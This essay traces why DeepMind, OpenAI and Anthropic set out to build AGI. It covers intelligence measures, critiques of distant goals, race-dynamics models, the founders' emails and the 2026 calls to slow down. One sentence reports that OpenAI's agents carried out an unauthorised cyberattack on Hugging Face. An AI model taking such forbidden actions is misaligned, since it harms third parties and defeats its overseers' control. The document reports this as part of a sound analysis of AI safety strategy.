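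Legg and Hutter had proposed a measure four years earlier. After surveying about 70 informal definitions, they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon followed by pi, is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The agent may be a program, a robot or a person pressing buttons.
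- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter considered only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
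- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the final score. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
- Σ means that the formula adds up the weighted results over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

Suppose the formula covered only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the maximum reward in the third and nothing in the others scores 1/1,024. A mediocre all-rounder that gets half the maximum in the first two and nothing in the third scores 1/16 + 1/64, which is 80 times as much. For the same reason, Deep Blue would have a very low score. Legg and Hutter expected it to do worse than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

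Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K(μ), a researcher would have to check every program shorter than the shortest one found so far, in case one of them also describes the environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. The researcher therefore cannot always tell whether a program still running will eventually produce the right output. There are also infinitely many environments to test. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical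 design for the agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable too, so nobody can build it.

Legg and Veness tried to approximate the score by sampling. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language with eight basic symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent collected. They no longer needed to calculate the weights, because a random process produces a particular program half as often for each extra bit of length. They also threw away any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one round. But the result depends on the language. In a language designed for lists, problems about lists have shorter programs and so count for more. A researcher could then raise an agent's score by making it good at those problems.

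Joel Veness and three other researchers offered a more practical test in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). They built software that let AI systems play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The test is a rough substitute for Legg and Hutter's formula. A limited set of games replaces all possible environments, the game score replaces the reward, and researchers usually count each game equally instead of weighting it by complexity. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives three reasons for using the games: they are varied, they challenge people, and they were made by an independent party, so AI researchers could not design them to suit their own methods.

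DeepMind's Atari results were thus a measure of generality as well as an impressive demonstration. But they showed only that the learning procedure was general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The games also have a lot in common. Each has a small screen, a joystick and a score, and none requires holding a conversation or planning a week's work.

Some doubts apply to the original formula as well as its substitutes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. A problem that a short program can describe may not be one that anybody needs to solve. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score very highly, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human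 senses. If a learning program scored higher than a person but could not run a shop, the formula would not be measuring AGI in the sense of a machine able to do what people do.

Their account of how colleagues received the measure is also evidence of attitudes before DeepMind existed. They had presented it in posters at several conferences and in a half-hour talk, and they reported that most people "start out skeptical but end up generally enthusiastic". One critic thought the work so obviously wrong that he would not explain why, and one of the authors chased him out of the conference centre and down the street, begging for a reason. The reception was warmer than the eye-rolling Legg later described, though his colleagues may have been happier to discuss a definition of intelligence than a plan to build it.

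### Neuroscience as a guide

A measure can show that one system is better than another, but not what to try next. DeepMind looked to neuroscience for ideas. One of Hassabis's examples was that the brain seems to replay experiences during sleep.

DeepMind's Atari system did something similar. It stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, so it could learn from the same moment of play many times. Because consecutive moments in a game look alike, mixing old and new ones also made the learning more stable. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used this technique, called experience replay, in the early 1990s to make programs learn faster. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to take the idea seriously, but engineers could also reach it without studying sleep.

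The brain is most useful as a guide when researchers have several plausible designs and too little time to test them all, because they can start with the one that resembles something the brain does. But the brain has many features that may have nothing to do with intelligence, just as birds have feathers that aeroplanes don't need. Researchers often cannot tell which features matter until they have built something that works.

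### Dreyfus on early success

Measuring progress is of little use if the approach can't lead to the goal. Dreyfus raised this problem in 1965 in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In several parts of AI, he saw researchers have a dramatic early success on an easy version of a task and then make less and less progress on the hard version.

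American agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary, and mainly learned how complicated language is. In 1957 one researcher expected a device that could read a whole printed page within about two years, and a more cautious colleague later suggested five. By 1965 both periods had passed, and no machine could cope with the variety of type in ordinary books.

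Some AI researchers defined progress as movement towards their ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, on this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The man is closer to the moon, but the tree cannot take him there, and what he learns by climbing it will not help him build a rocket. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy.

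Dreyfus also explained why he thought progress in AI would stop short of its goal. A good chess player notices that a rook is undefended before working through any moves, and without checking every piece in turn. Chess programs had to count through possibilities one by one. He thought people also understood ambiguous sentences and everyday situations by sensing what was relevant, and that digital computers could not do this.

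AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Herbert Simon had hidden his difficulties or exaggerated his success. Later events have counted against Dreyfus's specific claims. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through an enormous number of positions, which showed that a machine could win without noticing things as people do. Today's language models, which also run on digital computers, translate well and cope with ambiguous sentences.

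Language models, however, do not use the approach that Hubert Dreyfus attacked most strongly. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted researchers who used computers to manipulate symbols with others who used them to imitate networks of neurons. Language models belong to the second tradition. Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, but he was largely right that hand-written rules would not give them those abilities.

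His tree analogy is still a good test of the founders' reasoning. An early success is evidence of progress towards AGI only if there is some reason to think the same method will work on harder tasks. OpenAI admitted in its founding announcement that success at chess had not led to general intelligence, but it had no strong reason to think that labelling photographs would be different. Researchers later found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's size and its performance, but the founders did not have that evidence in 2010 or 2015. They were betting that deep learning would work on the harder tasks too.

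### Stanley and Lehman on distant goals

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, and his former student Joel Lehman objected to distant goals in general. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, published the year OpenAI launched, they attacked the belief that great achievements come from choosing an ambitious goal and "doggedly measuring improvement" towards it. They argued that the discoveries which lead to such a goal usually look nothing like it. One of Stanley's examples, as Buteau notes in *Lessons from Kenneth O. Stanley*, is the vacuum tube. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radios and telephones. An inventor in 1850 who funded only work that resembled a computer would have ignored the tubes.

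The idea came from Picbreeder, Stanley's website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Interesting images turned out to have ancestors that looked nothing like them. Stanley and Lehman then tested the idea on simulated robots. In one experiment, a program evolved robots to find their way out of a maze. When the program favoured robots that ended up closest to the exit, it tended to get stuck, because some dead ends were very near the exit and the correct route first led away from it. When it favoured robots that ended up somewhere new, it kept exploring, and eventually one got out. Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, concludes from such experiments that rewarding novelty can be a better way to reach a difficult goal than heading straight for it.

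This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach AGI by raising a score. A lab that keeps only the methods that improve its Atari results may discard an unusual idea that would have mattered ten years later. The argument from measurement assumes that systems closer to AGI will generally score better, and the maze shows how that assumption can fail.

A program can visit most of a maze by always trying somewhere new, but the space of possible AI systems is much larger, and a program might explore it for ever without finding anything useful. Atomic Object's *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”* also objects that a robot that only seeks novelty doesn't recognise that leaving the maze was the valuable result, so somebody still has to. Stanley accepts ordinary goals when people understand the steps towards them. A lab may therefore set near-term goals, such as a higher score at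 Breakout, as long as it doesn't assume that they lead to AGI.

Stanley's argument can even support research without a known route. He told UCF, his own university, that the demand for "accountability" had made people afraid to allow work when nobody could say where it would lead. On his argument, a funder who insisted on a credible plan for AGI in 2010 would have been making a mistake. But the argument favours funding many curious people with different interests, and gives no special reason to fund a laboratory devoted to AGI.

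The later history of AI partly supports both sides. Chip companies developed graphics processors for video games, and deep learning came to depend on them. Researchers at Google, outside DeepMind, designed the transformer to translate languages. Neither began as part of an AGI lab's plan, as Stanley and Lehman would expect. But OpenAI was looking for methods that might become general, and within about a year it was using the transformer to train language models. Its distant goal probably helped its researchers recognise the transformer as a stepping stone. OpenAI later hired Stanley to lead a team on open-endedness, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, so it was willing to fund at least some research that did not aim directly at AGI.

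## The argument that a careful lab should build AGI before others do

A large possible benefit is a reason for somebody to work on AGI. It doesn't explain why people who feared the technology should build it themselves. Several of the founders did fear it, and they had a further argument:

1. Someone will build AGI sooner or later, whatever any one group decides.
2. The people who might build it differ in how careful they are.
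3. Those at the front of the field will have a large influence on how it happens.
4. Careful people should therefore be at the front.

A founder can accept this argument without knowing how to build AGI, as long as he thinks somebody else might find out. In February 2016 Elon Musk told his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success might not pass 50% within two or three years, but would probably pass 10%. Ilya Sutskever replied the same day that OpenAI couldn't build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". For someone who distrusts a rival, a 10% chance that the rival will find those ideas is reason enough to look for them too. In July 2017 Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing, but wrote that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

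The lack of a known route made it harder to say what a careful lab should do. In 2015, being careful about AGI mostly meant having good intentions, because engineers can't design detailed precautions for a machine whose workings nobody can describe.

### Altman's posts and his email to Musk

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought the most likely danger was a machine that was indifferent to people and destroyed them while pursuing some other goal. He could not tell how close such a machine was, and wrote that researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away".

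In part 2 he asked governments to monitor the groups working on such machines, require safeguards such as computers with no outside connection, and fund developers who complied. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He also thought the outcome of the first superhuman machine would be very important. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

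On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He then asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a line Tech Emails quotes in its list of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A month later he proposed a lab with the mission "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation that he and Musk had been discussing until the lab was running.

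Within a few months, Altman had gone from asking governments to control AGI builders to planning to become one. He still wanted regulation, and may have expected it to come too slowly. But the email contains no argument for "almost definitely not", and the rest of his proposal depended on that claim. When OpenAI later claimed on its mission page that it could "influence the conditions" under which AGI was created, it also assumed that somebody would create it.

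### Promises about how the winner would behave

DeepMind's founders tried to keep control of their technology through a contract. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014, they reportedly secured an ethics board to oversee how their work was used and a ban on military uses. Google never published the board's membership. The founders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Such conditions are hard to enforce because founders give up most of their bargaining power when they sell. The conditions do not seem to have reassured Altman, who wanted someone to build AGI before Google did.

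OpenAI's founders planned internal safeguards. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in AGI development that left no time for precautions. But it also insisted on staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

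If a rival believed this promise, it would be free to slow down. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival was careful enough and how close it was to success. After years of trying to win, OpenAI's staff would have a motive to find fault with the rival's values. The promise also doesn't apply to a reckless rival, and in that case the argument that a careful lab should build AGI first would favour racing harder.

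OpenAI mentioned the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. However, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for the company's work without repeating the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This would allow a joint pause among several labs, which the Charter did not mention, but it commits OpenAI to much less than the clause did. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman wanted to give everyone access to AGI but did not discuss having many competing providers of it.

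### Anthropic's reasons for starting another lab

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a new lab, and *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons. Unlike the founders of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, they had scaling laws to support their forecasts. They put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, though they admitted that almost everyone who had made such grand claims about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

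Their main claim was that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones that exist, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a list of written principles, which weak models do badly. Using another company's model over the internet would not be enough, because researchers need to train the model and examine its inner workings.

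This is a better argument than the one in Altman's email, because a careful lab can do useful work even if another lab builds AGI first. A safety technique that Anthropic invents can protect people who use another company's model. But the argument only supports staying near the front, which a lab can do without leading.

Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research before offering it to the public. It generally did not publish work that made models more capable, and it planned to commit to building models above a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic said that if safety turned out to be nearly impossible,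 its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

In published notes headed *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, called the essay "awfully unpersuasive" on risk. It did not discuss the incentives of founders, investors and employees, who would all be under great pressure to go faster, or explain why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. This gap is serious because, in the worst scenario, the lab would have to argue for stopping the work that funds its staff's salaries.

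Other critics think Anthropic has already given in to that pressure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and then released models that did. Impressions from conversations are hard to check, and the 2023 essay contains no such promise. But the essay does say that Anthropic did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it is difficult to lead the field without doing so.

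### Whether someone would have built it anyway

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project shows how the claim that someone will build a technology anyway can be wrong. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would get one. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The scientists' fear had been reasonable but wrong, and by then the project no longer depended on it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

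OpenAI's founders also overestimated their main rival, DeepMind. Nobody built AGI within three years of Musk's email. In the same message, Musk wrote that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be good advice for a business, but it is dangerous in a race where safety matters, because each competitor will hurry to keep up with rivals that are further behind than it thinks.

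The founders had good reasons to expect somebody to try to build AGI. Google had bought DeepMind, several large companies were investing in deep learning, and computers were getting cheaper. No government was preparing to forbid the research. A dozen people would have found it hard to prevent AGI by choosing not to work on it.

But the argument also creates new competitors. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, so they started a lab. Some of their staff left to start Anthropic. Musk also left, and he now leads xAI. According to OpenAI (2024), he told his colleagues that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. Each group could say that AGI was coming anyway, but it made that more likely by starting another lab.

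The timing of AGI also matters. If a careful lab's work brings the date forward by five years, society loses five years in which to prepare. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei now argues that even an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on safety. If so, any time the labs took away by competing was valuable too. Amodei could reply that a year is more useful now, because researchers can learn from today's models and had nothing comparable to study in 2015. This is a good reply, though the labs also need to account for what they may have lost by reaching today's models sooner.

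### How an extra competitor can lower everyone's care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled such a race mathematically two years before OpenAI's launch. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins.

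The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all the teams end up choosing the same safety level:

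s = μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, they take every precaution.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams will each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth 1/2 to it, because its AI works half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would already have won half the time, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change.

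If a third team joins at the same safety level, each team wins only a third of the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 still gains 0.005 but now loses only about 0.0033, so every team has a reason to be less careful. The teams stop lowering safety when it reaches 1/3, and the chance of disaster is then 67%.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
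|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Reducing enmity between teams can improve safety more than removing a competitor. For example, three teams that consider losing to each other only half as bad as a disaster are safer than two that consider it a disaster.

A founder's lab could be more careful than the others and still barely reduce the risk. Suppose the third team always takes every precaution while the other two stay at 1/2. Its precautions hold it back, so it wins only one race in 24, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 48%. To do much good, a careful lab needs to be far more capable than its rivals or to persuade them to be more careful too.

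Armstrong and colleagues studied a case in which no team knows its own capability, and found it the safest of those they modelled. They thought real AI researchers were close to this case, because they did not know how hard AI was or "what routes are most likely to lead there". In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% when every team's capability is public. If the model is right, the lack of a known route made the early race safer, and labs had more reason to cut corners on safety once scaling laws gave them a better idea of where they stood.

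More competitors can make the race to build AGI less dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning, only the weak teams take risks with safety. Adding teams then makes a weak team less likely to win.

The percentages come from invented numbers, and the model leaves out a lot, including regulators and small accidents that could teach the teams to be careful. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything. But it raises a problem for the founders' argument, which treats care as a fixed quality of the people in charge. In the model, equally well-meaning people become less careful when another lab enters the race.

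### Alexander's objection and OpenAI's replies

In December 2015, Scott Alexander warned that a careless developer could download a careful one's methods. He had hoped that the best researchers would join the careful side and give it a lead large enough to leave time for the extra testing, but publishing the methods gives that lead away. In the race model, sharing everything is like reducing μ, because it makes the teams' capabilities more alike. When μ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions.

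Alexander also wrote on Slate Star Codex that he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google's Larry Page, but that the prospect of Page ruling worried him far less than the likely destruction of humanity. He suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way for a careful lab to keep up.

Altman had already given his answer in his launch interview with Steven Levy, who asked whether openness would help a Dr Evil. Altman thought many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people are decent and keep criminals in check. Greg Brockman repeated this in March 2016, in draft answers to a Wired fact-checker, but added that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". This argument assumes that people can control their AIs, which Alexander doubted.

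In its Charter, OpenAI later addressed part of his objection by saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Publishing less made it harder for a careless rival to copy OpenAI's work, but it also weakened OpenAI's original reason to exist. A lab that keeps powerful AI to itself is much more like the Google in Altman's email, and the public has to trust that its leaders are better people than Google's.

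### What Musk's lawsuit revealed about the founders' motives

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming they had betrayed the original mission by adding a for-profit arm. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims after about two hours of deliberation. The jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether his complaint was right (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* describes the main dispute as still unresolved.

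The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI kept to its mission, but the emails that came out during the dispute show that the founders believed the argument for a careful lab even in private, before they had a successful company to defend. They also show that much of the argument was about one competitor, DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

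In an email that Tech Emails lists among the exhibits, Sutskever later told Musk that he and his colleagues shared the concern that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". But they had the same concern about Musk. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who was relaying messages between them, reported that Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any one person having absolute control of AGI. OpenAI says that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The January 2016 email, apparently from Hassabis, had called OpenAI's approach dangerous.

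Each of these people agreed that AGI would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, and each had other people in mind. One of them may have been right. But if nearly every founder believes that his own group is the careful one, that belief is weak evidence that a new lab will be more careful than its rivals.

The emails have limits as evidence. Both sides chose which ones to publish or use in court. Altman was also writing to a possible funder whose fear of Google he probably knew about, so he may have stressed Google more than he would have in a private diary. Unlike later interviews, though, the emails record what the founders thought would persuade each other in 2015.

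### The calls to slow down in 2026

Later in 2023, Anthropic tied its development to safety standards, as planned, and pledged to pause if it could not meet them. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

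The change follows from the argument for having a careful lab. If AGI is coming anyway and a careful lab stops, less careful ones take the lead. But this reasoning would excuse a lab from stopping in almost any close race, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that labs are most likely to take less care in close races. A lab that will pause only when it is well ahead therefore offers little protection if it rarely has such a lead.

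Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. The essay appeared in September, after a July employee letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but that this was no longer enough. He was newly concerned that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

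Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider international agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, asked for restraint.

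Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei accepted that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult and would need government support. In June he had complained about slow politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes all day to say hello.

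In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended his decision to work on AI at all. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. When many groups can build powerful AI, then, how they build it matters a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to the top also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, and he points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can set an example from second place.

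The frontier labs have gained some of the influence they predicted, mostly over each other. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his success, but OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is public and also suggests that the labs influence each other. A professor could have written the September essay, but could not have opened a frontier lab to evaluators or pressured a rival to do the same.

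The labs have had much less influence over the pace. OpenAI expected to help set the conditions under which people would create AGI, and Altman hoped in 2015 that regulation would slow down the bad guys. Each lab became powerful enough to speed up the technology on its own, but they needed outside help to slow it down together. By September 2026 the heads of four leading labs had publicly agreed that the industry should control its speed. Each still feared falling behind competitors, however, and the governments that could have bound them all had not agreed to do so.

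## How a declared goal brought in staff and money before there was a method

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 but could not start work until January because Ilya Sutskever still had something to settle with Google. Sam Altman told Y Combinator that about ten people then met in Greg Brockman's apartment, feeling they had done something monumental. He remembers everyone next asking, "so what do we do now?"

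In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman described early OpenAI as a research lab with strong conviction but no real "action plan". In a conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025), he remembered the staff sitting at whiteboards trying to think of papers to write. The lab's declared goal had already helped it attract a strong research team and a $1 billion pledge.

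### The first plans

Altman believes OpenAI's founders wrote down three goals at an early off-site meeting, before they gathered in Brockman's apartment. The goals were to figure out unsupervised learning, solve reinforcement learning and never employ more than 120 people. OpenAI exceeded the staff limit long ago, but Altman thinks the other two goals pointed in the right direction.

They were research areas, though, not steps. The flip chart listed "figure out unsupervised learning", but in 2016 nobody had a generally useful way for a program to learn from raw data without labelled answers. The staff limit suggests that the founders expected AGI to come from a small group's ideas rather than from the huge computing projects that OpenAI runs today.

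*OpenAI technical goals*, published in June 2016 by Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Elon Musk, gives a fuller list of aims: a way to measure progress, a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could understand language usefully, and a single agent that could play many different games. Altman now says he had no idea that language models would be what worked, though he thinks his colleague Alec Radford may have. He readily admits to many wrong turns, but when he praises the original ideas as "so incredibly right", he is remembering the two aims that worked out and omitting the household robot.

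### Recruiting people who already believed

Altman said in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025) that "the pitch was just come build AGI." He argued that the goal was so heretical that it put off 99% of people and left only talented, original thinkers. According to Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is “Confident We Know How to Build AGI”*, he also recalled that people in 2014 were afraid even to talk to him about an AGI effort. Published reactions to OpenAI's launch were friendlier, but a researcher risks much more by taking a job than by writing a favorable blog post.

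A public goal can filter applicants before anyone interviews them. Researchers who find talk of AGI silly don't apply, and those who have privately wanted to work on it for years may apply right away. This suits an employer that needs very few people, but it could not have worked for a company that needed thousands of engineers. Altman's 99% is a figure of speech, but 1% of the almost 4,000 people at NIPS in 2015 would have been about 40, not far from the number OpenAI needed in its first year or so.

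The founders also did a lot of ordinary persuading. Altman noticed Sutskever in an online video and emailed him, but got no answer. Fortune (2025) reports that he then "stalked" Sutskever at a conference, caught him in a hallway and arranged a dinner.

Pay also drew researchers to OpenAI. The New York Times found in OpenAI's tax filings that the lab paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, more than $800,000, although Goodfellow had only joined in March. Both came from Google. Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times as large, so the goal mattered a great deal to him, but it was hardly his only reason for working there. The goal also did not keep everyone. Goodfellow went back to Google in 2017, and Andrej Karpathy left for Tesla the same year.

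A goal like this selects for people who believe in it, and Altman assumes that those who accepted were also better than those who stayed away. But plenty of people with little ability believed in AGI too, so OpenAI still had to choose among believers by the usual evidence, such as published papers. A team that agrees about the goal also has fewer people who will say that the plan is wrong. Sébastien Bubeck had already worried that nearly all of OpenAI's founding team came from one part of machine learning.

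In 2026 Altman claimed that of the roughly 50 people who believed in AGI and had the skills to work on it, about 45 joined OpenAI. Nobody can check this without a list of the 50 and knowledge of what each person privately believed in 2015. Joining OpenAI showed Altman that a person believed in AGI, so his count probably leaves out any skilled believers who stayed at universities and kept quiet.

His figure also leaves only five such people for the rest of the world. DeepMind had about 60 employees in January 2014 and kept hiring. If only one in ten of them qualified, DeepMind alone would have had six. Altman made a similar claim in 2025, saying that there "wasn't really anywhere else for them to go", though earlier in the same conversation he had recalled that DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead.

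### The pledge and the money that arrived

The founders chose the $1 billion figure partly for appearances. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

OpenAI says the non-profit received about $130.5 million in total donations, or 13% of the pledge, with less than $45 million of it from Musk. Musk gave a similar figure for his share in his 2024 legal complaint. The two sides agree on little else, so that figure is probably about right.

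The shortfall did little harm at first. The founders had expected to spend only a small part of the pledge in the early years, and the announced figure had already made the lab look secure to recruits. But the lab's costs grew as it used more computing. According to its tax filing, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its spending that year.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Altman remembers that the team showed Musk GPT-1, its first large language model of the kind it still builds, and that Musk called it "crap" and later sent "this really mean email" giving OpenAI a 0% chance of success. The published email, from December 2018, is harsh, but the 0% is Musk's estimate of the chance that OpenAI would be relevant beside DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He also wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars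 a year immediately. The email doesn't mention GPT-1, though Musk may have commented on it in conversation. Altman presents the email as a story about keeping faith when someone you admire says an idea will never work. Musk's main complaint in it was that OpenAI had too little money, and within three months OpenAI changed its legal form to raise more.

### The capped-profit company

In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship centre, an OpenAI speaker said that donors to a non-profit are "quite a bit harder" to convince than investors because they never get their money back. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so in March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a company that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. The original non-profit kept control.

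OpenAI capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Its announcement set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and said it expected lower caps in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. At that multiple, an investor breaks even on average with a 1% chance of the full payout, so investing could make financial sense even to someone who thought OpenAI would almost certainly fail.

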